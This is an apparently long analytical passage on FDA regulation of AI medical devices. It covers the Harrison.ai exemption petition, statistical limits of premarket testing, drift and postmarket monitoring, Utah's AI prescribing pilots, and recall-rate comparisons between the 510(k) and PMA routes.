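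The company's argument is an example of the second error. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), it says that radiologists in Sydney, London and Hong Kong can use software that checks a chest X-ray for hundreds of findings, while those in Chicago and Houston can't. Its nine US clearances cover 13 findings or conditions. In rural America, an X-ray taken at night may wait a long time for a reader, and the company says that "patients are the ones waiting". It adds that the FDA doesn't systematically track cases in which a maker responds to review by shrinking its product, for example by dropping findings or narrowing its uses. Where that happens, approval times don't show the full effect of review, because the reduced product still arrives on schedule. But the company doesn't give figures on how often this happens, and the software may have detected some of the dropped findings badly.

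The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition, pointing out that radiology AI can fail silently by missing a finding or putting an urgent scan too low in the queue. A company's success with mammograms is also weak evidence of how its next program will perform on lung nodules, where the images, patients and risks differ.

The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed nor rejected the petition. Its members worried that the work of checking software would pass to clinics, which aren't paid for it, and that small practices couldn't do it. If the FDA went ahead, the College wanted it to allow sales only to sites that joined an independent national registry comparing each program's performance across hospitals. That condition would have let researchers compare exempted programs with reviewed ones in the same registry, which they can't do with MAUDE.

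The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, even though the administration had told the agency to clear obstacles for health AI. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency argued that the exemption was against the public interest and that the law didn't allow it. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, notes that the new head of the FDA's digital health center had worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

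Much of the FDA's reply concerned whether users can catch mistakes. Harrison.ai had said that radiologists would readily spot a change for the worse by looking at the images. The FDA answered that nobody may know the true diagnosis until the software has misled someone. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The company had also pointed to the small number of adverse events, as HHS had in 2021. The FDA replied that false positives aren't recorded as adverse events, and that its own review may be part of the reason for the low numbers. The FDA's point about diagnosis is strong. Its explanation for the low numbers is plausible, but counting reports on reviewed products can't confirm or refute it.

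The FDA's best evidence came from its own files. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the FDA had put on hold every submission for the devices it cleared under one product code over several years, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the makers already had an authorization for similar software. The FDA concluded that clearing one product doesn't guarantee the quality of a company's next one, while Harrison.ai concluded that the FDA asks for the wrong evidence. Comparing each program as submitted with the version the FDA cleared would show whether the holds led to more accurate software or only to more paperwork.

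As a partial substitute, the FDA pointed makers to predetermined change control plans, in which it agrees in advance to a set of future updates. Harrison.ai says these don't solve its problem, and now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of studies that measure how much the software helps doctors. The College suggested the FDA consider something similar, provided only qualified readers use the software. A test of the software alone would have shown whether EchoGo Pro, the heart program cleared by comparison with a breast program, could recognize heart disease, but not whether doctors made better decisions with it.

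### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA had already loosened its rules for other software. On January 6, 2026, it revised two guidance documents, one on programs that advise clinicians and one on low-risk wellness products. Commissioner Marty Makary said in a video that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA, unusually, made these changes without asking for public comment.

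Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of several options generally counted as a device. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will now ease enforcement for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. The wellness document similarly eases enforcement for some products that take body readings such as blood glucose. According to Mondaq, the agency will also ease enforcement for some predictive software and has withdrawn its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software.

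The law firm Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* cautions that the updates are not wholesale revisions. Where the FDA has only eased enforcement, the software is still legally a device, and a later commissioner could tighten enforcement again without new legislation. It will be difficult to tell how much software the change affects, or how well that software works. A maker that decides its product qualifies doesn't submit a 510(k), so the FDA never publishes a summary of how the company tested it.

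## The case for watching products after release

Even when software goes through 510(k), the published summary often describes only a small test. Some researchers therefore think the length of review matters less than what people learn once doctors start using the product. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully for AI in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They argue that many typical AI faults show up only across large groups of patients or after the conditions of use have changed, though they don't propose abolishing premarket review.

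### What a few hundred patients can show

Suppose a maker tests its program on n patients and never sees a particular failure, such as bringing up the wrong patient's scan. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no such failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so the true rate may still be that high.

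Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices. Fewer than half gave a sample size. Among those that did, the median was 300, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. A test on 300 patients that finds no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. About three in four tests of that size would miss a failure that affects 1 patient in 1,000. If hospitals then used the program on 100,000 scans a year, that failure would occur about 100 times.

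For many questions the usable sample is much smaller. A device can miss cancer only in patients who have it, so if 60 of the 300 do, a device that catches all 60 could still have a true miss rate of 5%. The formula also assumes that later patients resemble the test patients. Of the 305 devices whose summaries described how the maker collected its data, 252 used only stored records. Among the 127 that gave a number of sites, the median was four.

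Lengthening a review is a slow way to find rarer failures, because halving the detectable rate takes twice as many patients. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 patients with no failures. The same formula also supports testing before sale, since 60 patients are enough to reveal, 19 times out of 20, a failure that affects 1 in 20. These figures support a modest test before sale and a careful count of failures after release.

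### Drift

A model can also become less accurate even if no one changes it. Babic and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In covariate shift, the patients or images change but their relationship to the disease stays the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. In concept drift, that relationship changes. For example, if doctors begin treating a condition earlier, the warning signs a model learned may no longer predict the same outcome. A premarket test can't measure changes that happen after it.

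The FDA's reporting system isn't designed to catch drift, because it collects reports of individual malfunctions. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong about the group, but doctors would have no clear malfunction to report, because any one patient with an 80% chance of disease could turn out to be healthy.

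The existing reports contain little information about such problems. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Several reports on a blood glucose meter described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. In the two reports classed as deaths, the families did not attribute the deaths to the device.

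Babic and colleagues want makers to report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have substantially changed. Makers would also check for groups of patients on whom the program does worse, and for similar patients who get different results. But they acknowledge that the patients a program is used on can change without the maker knowing. The hospital holds the scans and the eventual diagnoses, so a maker without access to them could report on time every quarter and still miss the change.

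### Change plans and clearances that expire

Finding drift helps patients only if someone fixes the program, and a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission. Yuba and Iwasaki (2023), in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, found eight AI imaging products whose makers had refiled after improving them, on average 348 days after the previous approval. GI Genius, a program that spots growths during a colonoscopy, needed a new filing to work with Fujifilm's endoscopes, and the FDA cleared it in 30 days. Much of the 348 days may therefore have gone to development, or to waiting while makers saved up changes to avoid frequent filings.

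Under a predetermined change control plan, regulators review an update before it exists. In the FDA's 2019 proposal, a plan would set out the range of changes the maker may make and the methods it will use to collect data and retrain the model. A maker might commit to retraining on images from new scanner brands, and to releasing the result only if it matches the old version on a fixed set of cases. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the FDA issued final guidance on these plans in 2024. However, a plan covers only the changes the maker foresaw, and allowing the maker to fix drift doesn't require anyone to look for it.

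The FDA has been slow to settle how makers should monitor AI devices after release. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the agency's draft guidance from January 2025, which advises makers to have a plan for monitoring performance after release. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices in real use, including which signals should prompt a response. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the 2025 draft was still on the agency's priority list in October 2026.

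*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests a stronger incentive, which is to let clearances lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Branden Lee and his co-authors found that 43.4% of AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. They suspect that the 510(k) process overlooks early failures, but the figure could also mean that users find some faults quickly. Either way, a short first clearance would make the company gather the evidence while selling the device.

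The deadline would be hard to set in months. Confirming that a failure affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 takes 3,000 checked cases. A chest X-ray program might reach that number in weeks, while a program for a rare disease might never reach it. A regulator could instead set the deadline as a number of patients. It would also have to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals depend on, and the FDA rarely orders even a recall.

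Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to work out with companies what evidence its rules should require. A few companies test their products under the regulator's supervision. One of the first products tested was a tool for detecting drift in other AI products. Because so few companies take part, the program is better at finding gaps in the rules than at measuring how often products fail.

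### Utah's prescribing pilots

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* raises the option of a controlled market introduction with closer monitoring, if devices from the faster routes turn out to have problems more often. Utah is trying something similar for AI that prescribes medication. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive some state rules for a limited period while a company reports its results.

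ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by Nolla Health, whose app issues prescriptions for acne. The app chooses from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe cases. Physician checks loosen over three stages. The table applies the 3/n formula to each stage, assuming one prescription per patient and no failures found. The middle stage covers 500 patients, or 400 if it ends with the 500th patient overall, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports.

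| Physician's role | Prescriptions checked | Failure rates that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | 100 | Above 3% |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards, daily | 400 to 500 | Above 0.6% to 0.75% |
| Reviews a weekly sample | 1,000 over 50 weeks, if the sample is 20 a week | Above 0.3%, by the end |

Approval in advance protects the first 100 patients, but it can miss rare faults. A failure that affects 1 patient in 200 has about a 60% chance of not appearing among those 100. Reviewing the next 400 patients' cases afterwards would give an 87% chance of seeing the failure at least once, but by then it would have reached a patient.

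When the physician checks only a sample, more failures happen before one is caught. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, will eventually sample about 10% of them. At that rate, an average of ten failures will happen by the time one is sampled. Rarer failures take longer to show up, but they affect just as many people by then. Sampling is therefore reasonable for acne creams but much less so for drugs where a single error could kill.

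These calculations assume that the physician recognizes a failure on seeing it. The physician sees the patient's details and the AI's choice, but not necessarily how the patient fared a month later. The pilots rely heavily on agreement between the AI and physicians. For Legion, a third company, which renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. At those limits, the true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6% after the first batch and 1.6% after the second.

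Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which might not pass Legion's test. But doctors can reasonably prefer different acne creams, so a disagreement about them may not be an error. Agreement doesn't prove safety either, because a busy physician may approve whatever the AI proposes. Utah's draft law of November 2026 tries to guard against this. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it.

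In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the program was already safe because a physician still approved every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot then, but it doesn't address what happens when a physician no longer approves every renewal.

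About three months into Doctronic's pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself had analyzed the cases in which its AI and the clinicians disagreed, and rated none above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), it can end the pilot at any time. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but it could fail to notice when a patient falls ill and goes to another clinic.

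Utah's waivers also apply only to state law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app raises the question of whether it is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### Harm before detection

Monitoring can't find a problem until someone gets hurt, and how many people get hurt depends on how fast the product spreads. Suppose an AI's prescriptions cause a serious reaction in 1 patient in 100, and a physician can spot the problem by reviewing the prescription. If a physician reviewed every case daily, the first failure would appear after about 100 patients, and the physician could stop the program within a day or so. If the company instead released the app to 100,000 people at once and waited for complaints, about 1,000 would have the reaction.

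Most of the protection here comes from limiting how many people use the product, which itself slows adoption. The more convincing version of this view therefore still slows adoption, but replaces part of the long wait before release with a slow expansion afterwards. This suits software better than implants, because a company can switch off a faulty program in an afternoon, whereas a surgeon has to operate again to remove a faulty hip implant.

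Monitoring after release also works only where errors are discovered quickly, and a missed tumor may not be discovered for years. Testing on stored scans with known outcomes avoids that wait and puts no patients at risk, so even strong supporters of monitoring have little reason to skip this testing.

### Who is watching

Monitoring also helps only if someone does it. The 510(k) route has fewer surveillance requirements after sale than PMA, so much of the work falls to hospitals. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias.

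The US health department's technology office later reported that, in the 2024 round of the survey, about four in five hospitals using such models said they did some evaluation or monitoring after installing them, a higher share than critics often suggest. But the figure is self-reported, many of the models were not FDA-regulated devices, and a single check soon after installation wouldn't catch later drift.

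Even a conscientious hospital may have too few patients to notice quickly that a program has become less accurate. Suppose a program that used to catch 90% of strokes now catches 80%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs to follow about 70 stroke patients. A hospital that sees 20 a year would need three and a half years. Fifty such hospitals pooling their results would need less than a month. This is a good argument for a national registry like the one the American College of Radiology wanted as a condition of exempting radiology software from review.

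The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, warns that hospitals won't widely adopt monitoring that costs too much or burdens their staff. It proposes focusing monitoring on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to ordinary safety processes. That seems sensible, but someone has to decide which devices need this monitoring before they have been used much, and a regulator would need some evidence from the maker to judge that.

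## Do slower routes have fewer recalls?

How much evidence a regulator should require before sale depends partly on whether requiring more has prevented failures in the past. The simplest test is to compare recalls of devices that came through PMA, the slowest route, with recalls of those that came through 510(k). Several early studies concluded that PMA devices had fewer recalls. A larger and more careful study found that they had more, but the two groups of devices are so different that even this result doesn't measure the effect of review.

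### Why early studies blamed the fast route

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, the president of a health policy think tank, and two colleagues examined 113 Class I recalls, the most serious kind, from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) had come through PMA, and eight were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the regulatory process needed reform.

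510(k) devices accounted for 71% of the serious recalls, but they are about 99% of the new devices that the FDA reviews. If the two routes were equally safe, nearly all of the recalls should have involved 510(k) devices. PMA devices were about 1% of the total and had 19% of the serious recalls, so on these figures they did much worse. In 2026, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* still made the mistake of citing the large 510(k) share of recalls as a reason to worry about faster routes.

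Ralph Hall, a law professor who also advised a coalition of 510(k) companies, made this objection to a Senate committee in his *Written Statement* (2011). He said the FDA received about 3,500 510(k) submissions a year, compared with 20 to 40 PMA applications. He divided 89 Class I recalls of 510(k) devices by about five years of submissions (19,873) and got 0.45%. FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* (2011) reported another analysis that put the rate at 0.48%.

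In her reply to Hall before the same committee, *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD* (2011), Zuckerman pointed out that his rate was too low because the FDA doesn't clear every submission and companies never sell some of the devices it does clear. Recalls can also come very late. A 2010 recall of more than 70 million IV tubing sets and catheters covered lots dating back to 2000.

Her better argument, which didn't depend on rates, was that the FDA had put these devices on a route meant for low and moderate risk, and then decided that their failure could kill. Abbott's glucose test strips, for example, came through 510(k), but a badly wrong reading can be fatal to someone with diabetes. Kramer and colleagues note that 13 of the 80 devices were officially Class III, the high-risk class that is supposed to go through PMA. This is a fair complaint about how the FDA sorts devices, but it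 doesn't show that PMA would have caught the faults. Kramer and colleagues add that the trials might have been too small to reveal them.

Two later studies divided recalls by approvals and still found a lower recall rate for PMA devices. Somberg, McEwen and Molnar (2014), in *Assessment of Cardiovascular and Noncardiovascular Medical Device Recalls*, counted 249 serious recalls from 2005 to 2012, which gave recall rates of 0.92% for 510(k) clearances and 0.45% for PMA approvals. Day and colleagues, in a 2016 orthopedic journal article, studied the 20 companies with the most recalls and concluded that 510(k) devices were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as PMA devices.

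### Counting devices properly

Jonathan Dubin and his colleagues reviewed this literature in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021). Most earlier researchers had looked only at recalled devices, without counting the devices on sale. They had not accounted for time on the market, although a device sold for ten years has had far more time to be recalled than one sold for two. They had also counted every recall of the same device, so one troublesome product could strongly affect the result.

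Another problem with the studies by Somberg and Day is what they counted as a PMA device. A maker that changes an approved PMA device files a supplement to the original approval. The FDA treats the changed version as the same device and lists any recall under the original's number. Counting supplements as separate devices therefore inflates the PMA total with entries that can never have a recall of their own. Dubin's group suspected that both studies had done this. Somberg's group counted 5,728 PMA approvals in eight years, while Dubin's found only 310 original approvals in ten.

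Counting supplements as separate devices can reverse the result. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA Approval Process* (Pellerin, Adamson and Janney, 2020) gives Day's raw figures of 1,461 recalls for 8,202 510(k) devices and 121 recalls for 7,789 PMA devices. If fewer than about 1 in 11 of the PMA entries were original approvals, PMA devices had the higher recall rate. A later study by Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) covered 373 original approvals and about 10,800 supplements, or roughly 1 original in 30 entries. At that ratio, Day's PMA devices would have had about 46 recalls per 100 devices, compared with 18 per 100 for 510(k) devices.

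Dubin and colleagues compared all devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or approved through an original PMA from 2008 to 2017, following each one to the end of 2019. They expected 510(k) devices to be riskier.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with at least one recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
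| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

To account for time on the market, they measured how long each device went from FDA authorization to its first recall, then compared the two groups. The hazard ratio was 2.74 (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44), which means that among devices not yet recalled, a PMA device was 2.74 times as likely as one in the other group to have its first recall at any given time. For Class I recalls, the ratio was 7.30 (4.39 to 12.13). The intervals are wide because there were few PMA devices, but even their low ends are well above 1.

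Repeat recalls mattered least. Among devices with any recall, 32% of those from 510(k) and 31% of those from PMA had more than one, so counting repeats would have inflated the recall counts for both routes about equally. Repeats can still distort small samples. In the 2023 study, a single heart pump accounted for 26 of the 193 recalls.

Dubin's counting method is biased in the opposite direction from Day's. A significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new 510(k), so the changed version counts as a new device with no recalls. A PMA device keeps the same number for life, so recalls of all its versions are counted together. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues found a median of 2.5 supplements per device per year, and each extra supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher hazard of recall. Some of the gap between the routes may therefore come from how devices are counted, though it is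 unclear how much.

Supplements also mean that some PMA devices have not been through the full review. Only 132 of the supplements were of a type that required clinical data. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached patients through a supplement to a device from the mid-1990s. Medtronic recalled it in 2007 because of high failure rates. A recall like this counts against the slow route, even though the version that failed did not have to meet all of that route's requirements.

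### Why the slow route can look worse and still work

The FDA sends devices to PMA because they are dangerous when they fail. A pacemaker would probably have more serious recalls than a powered wheelchair whichever route each had taken. Comparing recalls across routes therefore mixes up the effect of the review with the danger of the product, a problem called confounding by risk.

Comparing recall rates between the two routes can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 64% of high-risk devices would be recalled within nine years under light review, and that strict review prevents half of those recalls, lowering the rate to 32%. If moderate-risk devices on the fast route have a rate of 13%, anyone comparing the two routes would wrongly conclude that strict review increases recalls.

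Now suppose that strict review does nothing, and that 32% of high-risk devices would have had a recall anyway. The figures that a researcher would see are exactly the same. In general:

observed recall rate = rate with light review × (1 − share of recalls that strict review prevents)

The researcher knows only the observed recall rate, not what the rate would have been without review or what share of recalls review prevented. An observed rate of 32% could mean that review halved a rate of 64%, cut a rate of 40% by a fifth, or prevented nothing. The 13% rate for moderate-risk devices doesn't help, because it describes different products. So the 2.74 figure is not an argument against PMA, just as Zuckerman's 71% was not an argument against 510(k).

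We need to know how often high-risk devices fail when they get light review, and the Class III devices that went through 510(k) offer a rough estimate. William Maisel, a physician, analyzed recalls for the Institute of Medicine in *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*. He found that Class III devices were 5.6% of the 510(k) devices with recalls but only 1.7% of those without. His counts imply that about 19% of the Class III devices had a recall, compared with about 6% of the rest.

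Within the fast route, high-risk devices had about three times the recall rate of other devices. Dubin's group found a similar gap between the two routes, so the greater danger of PMA products could explain all of it, and PMA may add little. But the FDA probably left the less dangerous Class III types on 510(k). If so, PMA devices were riskier to begin with than the high-risk 510(k) devices yet had a similar excess of recalls, which means strict review did prevent some. Maisel's recalls also come from earlier years, so the comparison can't settle whether PMA reduces recalls.

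Recall rates differ a great deal among devices on the same route, even within one specialty. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*, found that 4.1% of lasers and similar devices had a recall, compared with 14.6% of implants (6 of 41). They attribute Dubin's result to the higher risk of Class III devices, not to a fault in PMA. That probably explains why PMA looks worse, but it doesn't show that PMA helps.

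Comparing devices within a specialty removes a little of the confounding. In Dubin's figures, 33% of PMA heart devices had a recall, against 13% of 510(k) heart devices. For all other specialties together, the rates were 24% and 10%. So the gap doesn't arise only because heart devices are more common among PMA devices, though the heart category still includes products as different as replacement valves and blood pressure monitors. The American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) shows the same pattern. PMA devices made up 29% of the heart devices with Class I recalls from 2013 to 2022, but only 3% of the new heart devices in Dubin's sample.

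Closer monitoring of PMA devices after sale can also reveal faults that would go unnoticed in a 510(k) device, making the slow route look worse than it is.

Grading probably distorts the Class I comparison in the same direction. According to Zuckerman, none of the 158 recalls of hip, knee and ankle implants from 2005 to 2009 was Class I, although a patient with a faulty hip may need a second operation and weeks on crutches. Nearly all orthopedic devices come through 510(k), so leaving out their recalls makes that faster route look safer. Dubin and colleagues think DePuy's metal-on-metal hip, which had a Class II recall, did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that was cleared the same year and had a Class I recall. Some products, such as Bayer's Essure contraceptive implant, leave the market without a recall.

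### Comparing high-risk devices with each other

To reduce the confounding, researchers can leave out 510(k) devices and check whether PMA devices with better evidence before approval had fewer recalls. Mooghali et al. did this in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (2026). They followed 193 treatment devices, approved by the FDA between 2014 and 2023, until July 2025. According to Craven's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (2026), 68 of the devices (35.2%) had a serious recall, a category wider than Class I, and 20 (10.4%) had a Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years.

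Most of the recalls (71.7%) had causes that predated approval, most commonly design, and only 10.6% had causes that arose afterwards. This is weaker evidence for stricter review than it first appears, because the main trials behind the approvals typically followed patients for only six to nine months. If a design fault makes an implant loosen in its third year, a nine-month trial won't reveal it. A longer trial might, but it would delay access for everyone outside the trial.

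Hall had sorted earlier Class I recalls by cause and reached a lower figure. He judged that 7 of 16 PMA recalls (44%) and 43 of 95 510(k) recalls (45%) came from problems that a premarket review could, at least in theory, have found. If PMA were good at removing such problems, they should make up a smaller share of PMA recalls than of 510(k) recalls. The two shares were nearly equal, but with only 16 PMA recalls, the true PMA share could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

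Mooghali's group found that most features of the devices, their trials and their regulatory history had no significant association with recalls. They saw this as a sign of "the limitations of premarket evaluation alone in predicting postmarket safety" and called for better monitoring. The features that were associated with recalls mostly reflect risk. Class I recalls affected 23.3% of life-sustaining or life-supporting devices and 4.5% of the others. Serious recalls were also more common among devices for which the FDA had required a study after approval (40.0% against 22.6%), either because the FDA requires such studies when it has concerns about a device or because the studies find faults.

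Trial design was the exception, with recalls less common after stronger trials, as advocates of strict review would hope. The weakest trials gave every patient the device and had no comparison, and 33.3% of the devices they supported later had a Class I recall. The figure was 12.4% for trials with a nonconcurrent control, which *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* describes as a comparison with earlier patients or a preset target. It was 6.3% for trials in which some patients received a different treatment.

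That is a fivefold difference, but it is based on very few devices. If each of the 193 devices belongs to one of these three groups, the only counts that fit the percentages and the total of 20 Class I devices are 3 of 9, 11 of 89 and 6 of 95. With only nine devices behind the 33.3% figure, the true rate for such devices could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. These counts reproduce the reported P value of 0.03, which is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if trial design had no effect. With one fewer recall among the nine, the P value would have been about 0.17. The gap between the two larger groups (12.4% and 6.3%) could easily be due to chance, with a P value of about 0.16.

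Confounding by risk also remains. Fourteen of the 20 Class I devices were life-sustaining or life-supporting. When patients with failing hearts have no other option, a trial that leaves some of them without the device may be unethical or impossible, so the most dangerous devices may tend to have the weakest trials. Adjusting for this would mean splitting 20 devices into even smaller groups.

The small numbers make it just as hard to rule out an effect for the features that seemed to make no difference. If half of the 193 devices had some feature, such as a larger trial, that cut the rate of Class I recalls from 14% to 7%, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The lack of associations is therefore weak evidence that premarket testing doesn't matter. And all 193 devices had passed PMA, so comparing them can show at most which kinds of evidence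 worked better, not what would have happened if the FDA had required none.

### What a comparison of routes is good for

Comparing routes does answer some practical questions. By Dubin's figures, about a third of PMA devices will have a recall within nine years, so a surgeon has reason to keep watching a device even if it was approved through the slowest route. For regulators, the figures show that most of the recalls are among 510(k) devices. Preventing one in ten of the first recalls among Dubin's 510(k) devices would have spared about 300 devices a recall, while preventing half of those among PMA devices would have spared 42. Even for Class I recalls alone, the figures would be about 22 and 8.

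Comparing recall rates between routes can't show how many failures the slower route prevented, because the routes handle different kinds of devices, such as pacemakers and wheelchairs, and a larger sample doesn't remove that difference. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare similar products that faced different requirements, such as AI devices that underwent very different amounts of testing or, better still, a single type of device before and after the FDA changed its rules.

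## Do better-tested AI devices fail less?

AI devices allow a fairer comparison than pacemakers and wheelchairs do, because nearly all of them came through 510(k) and the amount of testing behind them varies widely. Some makers tested their device on patients or patient records before clearance (clinical validation), while others reported no such test. Devices without reported validation have been about three times as likely to be recalled, but part of that gap probably reflects differences in the type of product.

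### How much testing the devices had

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents on 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that the maker had not done one for 218. For the other 180, they didn't include this information. Of the 505 reported studies, 193 used stored records, 41 followed patients forward without randomizing them, and 12 were randomized trials. The documents gave no design for the remaining 259.

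Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 devices and found randomized trials for six, which is 1.6% of the 368 whose summaries described a study design and 0.9% of the total. Three summaries reported outcomes for patients, such as survival. Makers described a safety assessment for 37% of the devices cleared before 2021 but 13% of later ones, although later summaries more often included measures of how well the device worked.

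Researchers studying recalls can hardly compare good trials with weak ones, because so few AI devices have strong evidence. They can compare devices that had some reported test with devices that had none, but this comparison is imprecise. The public summary leaves out some of what a company submits to the FDA, so a device with no reported validation may still have been tested.

### Two estimates of the effect

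Branden Lee and his co-authors, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. With other device features held fixed, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Because recalls are rare, the odds are close to the probability of a recall.

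Yijun Ren of the Politecnico di Milano, with Alan Fraser, Enrico Caiani and others, asked much the same question in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (June 2026). They modelled the time from authorization to recall for Windecker's 903 devices, 43 of which (4.8%) had been recalled by the end of August 2024. The table gives the raw counts beside the model's estimates for one typical product, a radiology machine with built-in software and no safety reports against it.

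| Clinical study in the FDA's documents | Devices | Devices with a recall | Modelled chance of recall within a year (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| Documents say there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

The raw recall rates differ threefold, but the modelled rates are much closer. For devices whose documents didn't mention a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. If the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result is consistent with a slightly lower risk of recall, no effect, or a risk three and a half times as high.

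Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing information is associated with recall. They counted a feature as raising the risk if there was at least an 80% probability that its hazard ratio was above 1, so a feature could qualify with up to a 20% chance that it has no effect or lowers the risk. The same rule led them to report that devices with temperature or labeling problems had a lower hazard of recall, based on one and two recalled devices. Overheating presumably doesn't make a device safer, so the rule can probably produce spurious associations. The 1.39 is therefore only a hint that evidence matters.

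### Why the two counts differ

Lee's group found 60 devices with recalls and Ren's found 43, though the two lists overlap almost completely. Lee's group searched for recalls up to three months later, which explains part of the difference but can't account for all 17 additional devices.

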